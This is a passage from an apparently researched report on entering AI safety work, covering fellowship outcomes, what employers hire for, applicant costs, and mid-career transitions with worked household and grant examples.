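At MATS the comparison would be less simple, because mentors make the final choice and no single score separates fellows from everyone else. The summer 2026 round had a cut-off at about 600th place, but people just above it hardly ever got an offer, so comparing them with people just below it would reveal almost nothing. The 63 or so people on the waiting list would be a better comparison group, leaving out any who later got in. With 120 fellows and 63 others, the difference would have a margin of error of up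 to about 15 percentage points either way, so Thomas-Walters is right to want several programmes to pool their data. Some people on the waiting list would also have gone to other fellowships, so the study would compare MATS with the next best option rather than with no fellowship.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, even if they would have come anyway. That aim is reasonable, and the same method could test whether MATS achieves it by comparing how long each group took to find a first job. Kidd also argued against choosing fellows at random as an experiment, because mentors are volunteers who want the best people. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out studying past applicants.

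A commenter objected that a study of borderline applicants would miss the top few fellows, who may produce most of a programme's benefit. Thomas-Walters answered that these fellows are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Both could be right, since a brilliant fellow who starts a year earlier because of MATS might matter more than several borderline fellows who would never have started without it.

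None of this would show whether the field gained anything when a fellow got a job. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the programme has mainly changed who does the work. To find out, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

### A route for young researchers

Kairos estimates that around 20 research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 from seven programmes for other kinds of work. The research estimate extrapolates from data up to late 2024, includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, and presumably counts anyone who does two fellowships twice. Even so, it is probably larger than the number of people who worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2025. Many fellows go back to university afterwards, but there can't be new research jobs for all the rest every year.

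The 300 places are also spread thinly across journalism, entrepreneurship, communications, organising student groups, and policy work in Washington and Brussels. Kairos thinks only 5 to 10 generalists a year get jobs in field-building through the existing programmes. Kairos runs programmes for generalists, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed, but Zurek's review also found very few.

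Clay had made a similar argument in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), after about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field. By Clay's count, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for non-researchers, and each of the three accepted at most 2% of applicants. Clay thinks this shortage excludes people who would be mediocre researchers but excellent organisers or advocates, and makes newcomers think that research is the only way in. Clay also thinks it gives former research fellows an advantage when they apply for management jobs, because employers see a fellowship as proof of commitment.

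Clay illustrated the last point with two candidates for a senior management job. One had done MATS and been promoted from researcher to research manager, while the other had an MBA and had managed people at a technology company. A commenter with a lot of hiring experience would have chosen the MATS candidate, arguing that a technical person can learn to manage but a manager without technical knowledge can't easily learn to judge research priorities. Clay replied that this argument had changed their mind.

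The objection doesn't apply to Helen, though it is a good one. She has managed people and already has the mathematics of an engineering degree, so this wouldn't be her first technical subject. A route designed for young researchers has no obvious place for someone who can already do half of a research manager's job.

Research fellowships may also have become less suitable for people who want to work out their views before starting experiments. In an online debate about MATS, a critic complained that half of the fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. The person from MATS disputed this, but agreed that more mentors now care mainly about doing research, usually in machine learning, and called that an improvement. Another participant, who was not early in their career and had no technical skills, had great difficulty finding a mentor who wanted someone to think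 and write. Most mentors seemed to have a specific hypothesis to test. One mentor had deliberately chosen fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, but such mentors seem rare.

Several new programmes are meant for non-researchers. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Astra has places for field-builders. Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for generalists. Residents spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project proposals, then carry out a project with their own budget and advice from experienced generalists. Some can continue for another three months. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first group, whose projects included support for student groups and a shared talent directory. Some residents worked as chiefs of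 staff at young organisations.

Kairos hopes most of the residents who want a full-time job will have one within a year of finishing, so the results won't be clear until summer 2027. Meanwhile, it has raised $50 million and is planning more programmes.

Two of the residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, run Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Helen could attend without resigning or telling her employer, but she would not produce any research there.

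## What do employers look for, and why do posts stay open while hundreds apply?

Fellowships train more aspiring researchers each year than AI safety organisations can hire, and a single vacancy can attract hundreds of applications. Yet employers say they can't find the people they need, and some posts stay empty for months. Either most applicants lack something the work requires, or employers fail to recognise the people who have it.

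### What employers say they want

John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research in late 2025 give the fullest account of what employers look for. He spoke to people at organisations including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. For technical posts, research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. For governance posts, the main gap was experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive. Teichman gives few numbers, so it is hard to tell a common view from one that two or three people held.

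Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours had surveyed 38 leaders earlier that year. According to Barnes, employers had trouble finding good chiefs of staff (who take work off a chief executive), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens familiar with the field's arguments, organisations and vocabulary. The leaders strongly advised applicants to publish their work, because employers need evidence that someone can do the job. They thought one to three years' experience was plenty for policy posts.

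BlueDot asked managers hiring for research, policy and communications similar questions. The managers wanted people who could run a project on their own and who cared about AI risk. One of BlueDot's illustrative profiles is an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system, even in an unfamiliar setting, which could be shown by years of experience or a few impressive projects. BlueDot concluded that lack of context was the biggest barrier for capable people, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it recommended its own free course.

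Barnes and MATS Research seem to disagree about experience. Barnes tells readers they don't need ten years of it, while MATS Research describes employers searching for senior people. Job advertisements seem closer to the MATS account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or head, and only 6% (four posts) were open to people early in their careers. But among the 11 posts that stated a minimum number of years' experience, the median was four. The eight organisations were those whose vacancies a program could collect automatically, so they may not be typical.

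Employers seem to use "senior" for someone who can work without much help, which can take three years to learn or more than twenty. Helen, the safety engineer from the chemical industry, has far more than four years' experience, but an employer would want to know whether, in her first few months in AI safety, she could decide what to do next without asking anyone.

### The shortage of supervisors

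Employers care so much about independence because they have few people who can supervise. Suppose a research group has three senior researchers, each of whom can supervise four juniors well. It already has 12 juniors and enough money for 20. Supervising a thirteenth, however able, would take time from the other twelve, so the group leaves the money unspent. A fourth senior researcher would do their own research and make room for four more juniors. One person who worked on an earlier MATS report gave a higher estimate of five to ten extra researchers for each new manager.

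A group in this position hires only people who need very little supervision. Interviews and CVs are poor evidence of that. MATS Research found that the strongest signal was a reference from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate. References from professors counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". An AI safety researcher who has supervised 15 fellows can say that a candidate was the second best of them, and an employer who knows the researcher can judge how good that makes the candidate. This is one reason fellowships matter so much for hiring.

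The shortage may also sustain itself. Junior researchers become senior ones by working with senior people, so an organisation that turns juniors away now will have fewer supervisors in five years.

Some of the employers wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, which they thought was too short to show whether someone could do research independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. Either would be difficult for someone with a full-time job and a mortgage.

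The shortage doesn't explain every unfilled need. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors, but their own limits on staff numbers stopped them hiring.

Applicants have asked why the field doesn't fix the problem. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, contrasted the field's talk of urgency with the small number of jobs. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack context or a particular skill, and that organisations may not have the management capacity to take on more staff. Nick answered that organisations should then spend money on middle managers and training, as technology companies did when they expanded during the pandemic. This is a good answer, because a new manager also needs somebody's time, but only for the first few months, and then saves the organisation far more time.

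### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

After 31 interviews in early 2024, MATS sorted the people technical organisations wanted into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to decide what to try next. Connectors link theory with experiments and come up with new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research, but mainly make other researchers more productive by managing people and projects.

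At the time, AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also most wanted experienced Iterators, as the founder was usually a Connector with more ideas than people to test them. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators. Hardly anyone wanted another Connector, and one interviewee said plenty of people had ideas but the ideas often weren't very good.

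By late 2025 technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but AI companies now wanted ones with exceptional research taste. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in policy, where someone has to turn a technical idea into something a government department can carry out. Interest in Connectors had risen most. Most of the technical organisations MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. This forecast is a weak basis for planning a career, because nobody has formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, and the people MATS interviewed that year disagreed about what the field would need later.

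The 2024 interviews also suggested how easily employers could hire each type from other fields. Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside, because people learn to think well about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it. Iterators from outside could need six months or more of extra training. Amplifiers were the easiest, since many industries teach management, and organisations had often succeeded with Amplifiers who knew little about AI safety. On this evidence, Helen should look for Amplifier posts first. But MATS also reported that too few Amplifiers were arriving from other fields to meet the demand.

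### Senior generalists

Employers have particular trouble finding experienced generalists. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* draws on two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's. In both, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, director of operations and senior programme manager. One expert found good programme managers much harder to recruit than researchers, because fewer people want the job.

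These vacancies limit how fast an organisation can grow. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. Somebody has to recruit about 40 new people, decide who manages them, and replace the informal habits that worked when everyone shared a room. A researcher who has to do this work gets less research done and may do the work badly.

Research experience is rarely the main requirement for leadership posts. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* includes 349 advertisements for such posts. The job board labelled 52.4% of them as needing management skills, 35.5% operations skills and only 8.6% research skills. The labels record only the most important skills, so many of these posts probably require some technical knowledge too.

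Management experience isn't enough either. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations want senior people who are committed to reducing the risks of AI, but mostly have to choose between committed junior candidates and uncommitted senior ones. Foundations have the same difficulty hiring grantmakers. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander recalled asking a grantmaker why foundations didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such work. The grantmaker replied that they needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six or more years' work experience, whose focus was AI safety.

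80,000 Hours describes the ideal candidate for a chief operating officer's job as someone who might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. Helen may have managed 60 people in a department that has stayed the same size since 1995. She would have real management experience, but she wouldn't have learned from it how to set up a payroll, a hiring process and a staff handbook in the same six months.

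Senior managers may not see the vacancies. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* (EA stands for effective altruism) points out that recruiters or former colleagues usually approach them, and that they don't compete with 200 other applicants. They are also used to joining unfamiliar industries and learning quickly. The essay suggests that employers approach good managers directly, check that they care about the work, and give them paid time to learn the rest. Its writer has worked with many such managers but gives no examples of AI safety organisations trying this.

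### The view from experienced applicants

In 2026 two experienced professionals who were themselves trying to enter AI safety interviewed 25 people about hiring. Eighteen had careers elsewhere and were seriously trying to join the field, and the other 7 led organisations or worked in recruitment and talent development. The 18 averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Most of them came to the interviewers through an earlier article about how hard it is for such people to get in, so the sample probably includes too many who were struggling. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking, so a success rate can't be calculated from their figures.

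The counts are easy to misread, because some refer to applicants and others to employers.

| What they reported | How many | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Employers are very cautious about hiring | 7 | Applicants |
| They didn't know which signals employers wanted | 9 | Applicants |
| Further effort no longer felt sustainable | 7 | Applicants |
| They had begun building something of their own | 5, with 3 more considering it | Applicants |
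| Screening questions tested familiarity with the community | 5 | People on the hiring side |
| Credentials from outside the field were hard to read | 3 | Organisations |

One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with what they had submitted. A third, with about 15 years in senior digital product jobs, found that organisations couldn't think of any use for the applicant's skills.

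The interviewers don't say how many of the seven who found further effort unsustainable had given up. Some people run out of money, and others can't tell whether another six months would help. At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had received a career-change grant or a place on a paid fellowship.

One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. An interviewee reported that reviewers spend about 30 seconds on each CV, while another account puts it at about five minutes per candidate. Reviewing all 670 would take under six hours at the faster rate and about 56 hours, or nearly a week and a half of one person's work, at the slower one. Someone reading for 30 seconds will recognise the name of a well-known fellowship, but is unlikely to work out what a process safety manager does and why that experience might be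 useful.

Rejected applicants seldom learn what went wrong, and seven interviewees called for better feedback. Without it, Helen can't tell whether she needs to learn more, explain herself better or stop applying. *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants* (Gergő, 2026) describes a partial solution that takes little effort, which is to send a group of rejected applicants the same email about their common weaknesses. One weakness listed in Gergő's email was a limited network in the field, which applicants may already have suspected was a problem.

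### The hours applicants spend

The two interviewers estimated what a hiring round costs the people who apply. If 500 people each spend 4 hours on an application, the total is:

500 × 4 = 2,000 hours

The applicants who don't get the job spent 1,996 of those 2,000 hours. Even if 90% of the applications were careless ones that an AI model wrote in seconds, the other 50 people, at 4 hours each, would still have spent 200 hours, or five full working weeks, on one post.

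Four hours per applicant is an assumption, and probably too high for people rejected at the first stage. If all 500 spend an hour on a form, 50 do a four-hour work test and 10 have three hours of interviews, the total is 730 hours (500 + 200 + 30). Some forms take much longer than an hour, though, and five interviewees complained that employers understate the time a good application needs. The applicant who logged their hours in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) spent 3 hours on the first stage for the Astra fellowship and 17.5 hours in all.

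Employers would probably lose more from having fewer applicants than two applicants suggested in the debate that Nick started. One argued that employers would choose someone almost as good if only a tenth as many people applied, and the other supported closing a vacancy after, say, 70 applications. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best selection methods are only moderately correlated with later job performance. If the correlation is 0.5 and ability follows a bell curve, an employer choosing one person from 50 random applicants would on average get someone at about the 87th percentile of ability. Choosing from 500 would raise that to about the 94th. The employer would notice the difference, but at 4 hours each, the extra 450 people would spend 1,800 hours applying.

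### Are there too few qualified applicants?

People who run programmes for generalists report that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy often attracts five or fewer among hundreds of applications. They have a reason to stress the shortage. But one hiring manager in the 2026 interviews reported routinely finding at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance.

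The two accounts may be compatible. The manager's 20 were good enough for the next stage, but not necessarily good enough to hire. The lower figure includes only people who combine general competence with strong commitment and meaningful context. If 100 of 500 applicants could do the work, and one in 20 of those had the context, only five would be left. So competent people aren't necessarily scarce, and the number of qualified applicants depends heavily on whether context is really necessary.

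Some applications are also worse than they look. Employers described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed.

Other suitable people never apply. 80,000 Hours runs a headhunting service that handled 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, according to an advertisement on the job site Escape the City. In another advertisement, 80,000 Hours (2026) says that roughly half the people employers hired in its searches had never been in its database, which is a large list of interested people.

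### Are employers choosing badly?

The evidence for poor selection is stronger, and some of it comes from employers. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested whether applicants had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. Helen could care deeply about AI risk and still fail these questions because she has been busy running a safety department, while someone who couldn't run a department could pass them after two years of conferences.

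Outsiders also face assumptions about their old professions. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound. But the worker had spent much of that career making decisions about new problems with too little information.

Work tests are fairer if they test the right thing. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how a London research group hired seven researchers at once. The group paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then marked the proposals anonymously. This cost about $10,000, or $1,400 per post. Draganov found that the work test and references gave the best evidence of ability, while interviews mainly showed whether people would get on. The team was only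 about four months old, so he couldn't yet compare the scores with how well people did the job.

Anonymous marking stops an unfamiliar CV from counting against an outsider, but applicants still need to know the field. The test asked them to identify a gap in AI safety research, explain how they would tackle it, and say how they would spread the results. An engineer who had never read any AI safety research would do badly. That seems right for a research job, but the test would be poorly suited to choosing a finance director. One of the 2026 interviewees described a test that used different skills from those the job description centred on.

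Google DeepMind's safety team gives outsiders a little more room to explain themselves. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say they have no single type of person in mind. The team encourages applicants to send two paragraphs in simple, blunt language, one on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to join, and promises that a real person will read them. Applicants still have to be fairly skilled engineers. They may use AI coding agents in the engineering interviews, and the team expects that most who choose not to will fail.

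### Are employers too cautious?

Seven of the applicants thought so. Some had met employers who said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. The applicants contrasted this with the field's grantmakers, who readily fund projects that may well fail.

Employers have good reason to be cautious. In a small organisation, a poor hire uses up the time of the few people who can supervise. A commenter on Nick's post noted that a company with tens of thousands of staff can take more risks on any one hire. CVs can also mislead. One organisation found that applicants with impressive operations experience were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone whose background seemed less suitable did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using their own judgement. This is a good reason to test applicants before hiring them, and to include people with unusual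 backgrounds in those tests.

Whether caution pays depends on how much harm a bad hire does. Suppose a good hire is worth 10 units a month, and a bad one costs 20 units a month for six months and then leaves. An employer can hire now, with an 80% chance of a good hire, or search for another six months and raise the chance to 95%. Over the next year the expected results are:

- Hire now: 0.80 × 120 − 0.20 × 120 = 72
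- Keep searching: 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 120 = 51

Hiring now is better. If a bad hire does three times as much damage, the results become 24 and 39, and the employer should wait. A bad chief executive could easily do that much damage, but a bad events coordinator probably couldn't, so eight months of tests are much harder to justify for someone managing a small team. Waiting also looks worse to the many people in AI safety who expect the next year or two to matter most.

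### Is context really necessary?

80,000 Hours gives three reasons for requiring it. Senior staff have to make decisions for which ordinary business experience isn't enough, such as how to budget if AI might transform the economy within a few years, or which donors and journalists to work with. People tend to do better work, and enjoy it more, when they believe in an organisation's purpose. Training also takes time that busy colleagues don't think they have. The requirement is lower for well-defined work, such as building a personnel or IT system. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that organisations can usually hire lawyers and finance staff from outside the field, but want programme managers who already know it.

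Getting started is hard because employers want proof that a candidate can make good strategic decisions in AI safety, and there are few ways to practise that without a job in the field. Employers rely instead on referrals and conversations at conferences, which puts busy people in other professions at a disadvantage.

People disagree most about how long it takes to acquire enough context. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that experienced professionals could do it with about a week's reading and a weekend workshop. A commenter doubted this, except perhaps for operations staff, and argued that making the field hard to enter is useful because it selects for commitment. It does, but it also favors people who have no young children and little to lose financially, as the commenter partly conceded.

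In an earlier round of seven interviews and one written reply, several employers told the two career changers that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist posts in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions. That person learned what they needed within weeks and made the organisation much more effective. Employers disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle, and another thought seniority mattered more.

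One success shows that at least one employer found context quick to teach in a post where outside experience was valuable, though not how often such hires fail. The same may be true of programme managers and heads of operations, the posts employers find hardest to fill. An employer could test this by paying ten experienced outsiders to spend a week reading, then giving them the same anonymous work test as its usual applicants. At the London group's rate of $50 an hour, the reading would cost about $20,000, probably less than it would cost to go a few months without a head of operations.

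## What does a move in mid-career or later take, and what help is there?

Few employers pay outsiders to learn the context of AI safety, so people who move in mid-career mostly learn it in their own time and at their own expense. Jim Chapman, who became Operations Director of MATS in June 2025, kept unusually good records of how he learned it.

### From urban planning to MATS

In 2023 Chapman was 57 and could have retired within a year. He had degrees in mechanical and civil engineering, but he had spent his 30-year career making towns healthier and greener, the last 20 years at an urban planning consultancy. He hadn't applied for a job since 1994. His son got him interested in AI risk, and he eventually grew tired of worrying about it without doing anything.

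In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), Chapman estimates that he spent about 740 hours on the move between late 2023 and the end of 2024, or roughly 12 hours a week. He spent about two thirds of that time learning, including three courses, 100 podcasts, four conferences and 136 one-to-one conversations of 20 to 30 minutes. He divided the rest fairly evenly between applying for jobs, doing contract work and trying to create a job for himself.

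At first he assumed his old experience would count for little in such a different field. He didn't realise until about April 2024 that he could offer his existing management skills, and nearly all his applications that year were for posts such as head of operations or chief of staff. Three employers told him they had 130, 170 and 372 applicants.

Chapman's most useful rejection came from the Tarbell Fellowship, a journalism programme, which sent unsuccessful candidates for an operations job a list of what the successful ones had in common. The work test had three tasks, too many for the time allowed, and the best candidates noticed this and chose what to do first. They also often had a record of working to reduce AI risk, which Chapman was only beginning to build.

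He made 21 applications in 2024 according to his first account, and 24 according to the update to *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*. He doesn't explain the difference, but 24 fits his other figures better. He applied for 27 more jobs in the first four months of 2025, which makes 51 in all, and he reports 50 rejections before MATS hired him. In those four months he also did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510, and had eight interviews with five organisations.

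Chapman made his most useful contacts through the first incubator run by Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. He was reluctant to apply because he wanted a job rather than an organisation to run, but his search was taking longer than he had hoped. The incubator accepted about 10% of its 250 or so applicants and took 15 hours a week for five weeks. There he met researchers from Cadenza Labs, which works on detecting dishonesty in language models, and he spent the next six months as their unpaid, part-time chief operating officer, mainly writing funding proposals. He also did contract work for two security start-ups and drew up the first operations budget for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he had applied unsuccessfully for a job.

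### What had changed since 2023

Chapman concluded that he already had the skills he was offering MATS before he thought of changing career. Since then he had gained context and references. Three of his references came from people he had met during the search, and only one from urban planning. MATS's directors knew, or knew of, all the AI safety organisations on his CV. Before his interviews he asked nine of his new contacts for advice, and they put him in touch with three people who had connections to MATS.

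His figures partly support this explanation. By his first count, 5 of 21 applications led to a work test in 2024 and 7 of 27 in 2025, about a quarter each year, so his growing context doesn't seem to have helped much at the first stage. But he mentions only one interview in 2024, a recorded one, and eight in early 2025. Employers tend to interview people and check references late in the process, when his contacts would be likely to help.

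Persistence could also explain a lot. Someone who has a 2% chance at each application and never improves has a 64% chance of at least one success in 51 independent attempts.

The diagnosis fits what other people report. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* draws on conversations with dozens of professionals at conferences. Typically they take an introductory course, apply for very selective jobs and get rejected early without being told why, even for posts more junior than the ones they have held.

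Chapman was also able to wait, because he had a supportive family, a job with reduced hours, money for conferences and no deadline for finding work. An equally able person without savings might have stopped in November 2024, when Chapman doubted that the move was possible. Since MATS hired him for his experience of running organisations, his case is a better guide for engineers who have become managers than for those who still do design work.

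### Moves that stalled or failed

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, describes six months of effort that by June 2026 had produced promising leads but no paid work. She became alarmed about AI in late 2025 after watching a video. She then took an introductory course, got advice from two careers services and did two unpaid projects while supporting herself with commercial work. For AISafety.com, she researched what users wanted and redesigned the events page. For IAIGA.org, she redesigned the whole site, rebuilt it to cost less to host, and set up a database of signatures.

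People kept advising her to write in public to show her commitment. She doubted this was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts and thought applicants should demonstrate success at the kind of work they wanted to do. Marais had arguably done that already, since anyone can look at a website. People in operations have more trouble because outsiders can see very little of work such as running a payroll well.

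*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a software developer's own attempt, which took much longer and got less far. After about five years of programming in Montreal, the developer took a master's degree in Canada to prepare for policy work, hoping to help machine learning researchers and policymakers understand one another. The preparation included a thesis on how states could get ready for an AI crisis, regular summaries of safety research for a senior official, and a government internship. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation connected to the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies. None offered an interview. After a year, the developer no longer had the energy to continue.

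The postmortem gives several reasons. Canada had few such jobs, and applicants who had already worked in AI governance were a safer choice. The plan also depended on employers seeing that they had a problem, and translation is hard to sell to two groups that think they already understand each other. Officials and researchers had kept telling the developer how well qualified they sounded, so encouragement in conversation is weak evidence that an application will succeed.

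*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes another senior software developer, who expected in early 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI lab within about six months. Then Russia's war with Ukraine began, and the developer emigrated that summer while trying to learn a new subject in English. They went on to spend 453 hours on a single project, which led to a workshop paper, and later wished they had stopped and published much sooner. They got a better result from a UK AI Security Institute bounty scheme, which took a few hours of applications and about three weeks of work. By then, however, they were working independently rather than at a lab.

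In *Deco's quick takes*, Deco describes learning fairly quickly that research was the wrong goal. Deco was a 36-year-old app developer who had lost a job, had severance pay and savings, and allowed 12 months to change careers. On a two-week course in Oxford, Deco was often the weaker partner in programming exercises, despite a year's experience with image classification. While applying to SPAR, Deco realised that they had little interest in reading and writing papers and decided to look for engineering work. It isn't clear whether Deco found any.

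In 2017 a web developer left a job to follow a study plan from Dario Amodei, who also advised Daniel Ziegler. Ziegler studied for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. The web developer studied for a year, got no offers, felt too burned out to interview even for ordinary machine learning jobs, and went back to web development.

All of these people could program before they started. A chemical or civil engineer who wanted a technical research job would usually have more to learn than they did.

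### What the move costs

Unpaid work is one of the less obvious demands of a move into AI safety. Chapman got references from his, but Marais has heard of newcomers feeling exploited, because they care about the cause, have to work for nothing before anyone will pay them, and feel expected to make sacrifices. Organisations normally pay for a website redesign. The commitment can be small, though. One client of the advice service Successif volunteered for four organisations. The smallest commitment was a two-hour workshop, and another was an hour a week for three months. The client was eventually invited to join an advisory board.

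Relocation is harder to do in small amounts. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is by someone who lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, where they didn't naturally meet other alignment researchers. For family reasons, they didn't want to move. AI Safety Camp in Toronto accepted their research proposal, but the writer couldn't raise enough money to live on from March to May. Marais would also like more opportunities that don't require moving for months at a time.

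A candidate abroad may need a visa, a flight and time off work just to be considered for a job. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* reports that some work tests require candidates to attend in person for several days.

People from outside English-speaking countries have further difficulties. The developer who emigrated found that keeping up with research meant reading 200 to 300 words of English a minute. Aleksei Khvostov, who has more than 15 years' work experience, points out that translation alone wouldn't be enough, because newcomers also have to learn American and British career customs and the field's style of argument.

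Older applicants may also face prejudice. A commenter on Marais's account had attended a BlueDot session for generalists where many of the people asking questions were convinced their age counted against them. West had just written that putting "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people and attracts untalented old ones. West later explained that the aim was to find a word that meant skill rather than length of service, and denied any reluctance to hire older people. MATS hired Chapman when he was nearing 60, so age is not always a barrier, but one case can't show how common the prejudice is.

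Family duties mainly limit the time available. Chapman's 12 hours a week would be a lot for the parent of a six-year-old, but his own son was old enough to have introduced him to the subject.

### A household example

Lost pay is usually the largest cost. Suppose Helen, the 45-year-old safety engineer, takes home $6,000 a month and her partner takes home $3,500. They have a mortgage and two children, spend $8,000 a month, and are willing to use $45,000 of savings. If Helen worked half-time, she would take home $3,300, slightly more than half her present pay because her tax rate would be lower. Her search takes 18 months, about as long as Chapman's.

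| | Helen keeps her job | Helen goes half-time | Helen resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income per month | $9,500 | $6,800 | $3,500 |
| Left over or short per month | $1,500 left over | $1,200 short | $4,500 short |
| How long the savings last | She doesn't need them | About 3 years | 10 months |
| Pay lost over 18 months | None | $48,600 | $108,000 |

If Helen resigns, her savings run out eight months too soon. If she goes half-time, they last, and she has about 20 free hours a week, more than Chapman used. But many plants wouldn't let a safety manager work half-time. In that case she should probably keep her job, study in the evenings and weekends, and resign only when she has a job offer, a paid fellowship or a grant.

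A permanent pay cut could cost her more than the search. If her new job pays $1,000 a month less after tax and she works for another 20 years, she will take home $240,000 less. That worry is reasonable if she joins a small nonprofit, but an AI company might pay her more than she earns now.

### Free advice and its success rates

Several organisations offer experienced people free advice. One of them, Successif, works with people in mid-career or later who want to reduce the risks of AI. Its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people. One client, an engineer, was offered a communications job at a technical organisation, and another, a school principal, was offered a research manager's job at a think tank. A third talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable post.

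Successif warns its clients that studying can become a way to put off applying for jobs and approaching strangers. This seems good advice for engineers, who may well find it easier to take another linear algebra course than to go to a conference. Successif persuaded Chapman to attend his first one. The organisation says it can't guarantee anyone a job, but it doesn't give the proportion of its clients who have found one.

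*Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* (2026) reports that 79 of the 359 people (22%) in the first seven rounds of High Impact Professionals' six-week course have moved into "high-impact careers". That figure covers every cause the organisation considers important, and its examples include the Malaria Consortium as well as MATS, so the share who went into AI safety must be lower. Another 160 were "taking concrete actions", which can mean volunteering. Chapman would have fitted that description during his six months of unpaid work.

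High Impact Professionals corrected its earlier figures in its results for 2025, removing a few career changes that never happened. It estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes that year, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers. Even if only a handful of those changes depended on its help, the programme was probably cheap for what it achieved. But, as with the fellowships, nobody has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

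Adding up the successes of different services would also exaggerate the total, because several services can count the same person. Chapman used Successif, High Impact Professionals, Consultants for Impact, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and Catalyze Impact, and all six could truthfully count his job change as a success.

### Grants

BlueDot's Career Transition Grants offer $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving into work on AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. The application takes around 45 minutes, and applicants get a decision in about two weeks. Without her salary, Helen's household would be $54,000 short over a year, which an average grant would roughly cover, before any tax.

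BlueDot's grant recipients have to work on the move full time, so Helen couldn't combine a grant with a half-time job. If she found a post after seven months, she would have to return the rest of the money. She would also need to show past work, such as research, writing or a technical project, although strong work in another field can count. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. It publishes the number of grants but not how many people applied or how many recipients found work.

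Helen might do better to start with one of BlueDot's Rapid Grants, which pay up to $20,000 for a project or for trying out an idea. According to *Grants*, BlueDot has made 1,359 of these, worth $4.3 million in total. The average is only about $3,200, but that would replace about two weeks of Helen's pay, which might give her enough time to do a first small piece of AI safety work to show employers.

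Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also makes career transition grants. It supported the developer who emigrated in 2022. The money helped but wasn't a stable income, so a grant can run out long before the move is complete.

### Workshops and headhunting

Lateral Workshop tries to help people before they have to give anything up. According to *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals*, its organisers found that experienced people rarely lacked useful skills but often couldn't see where those skills were needed, and could guess wrong. A specialist might expect employers to want their technical knowledge when their understanding of people is what carries over. The organisers summarise the present route into operations as an introductory course and then "get hired, somehow".

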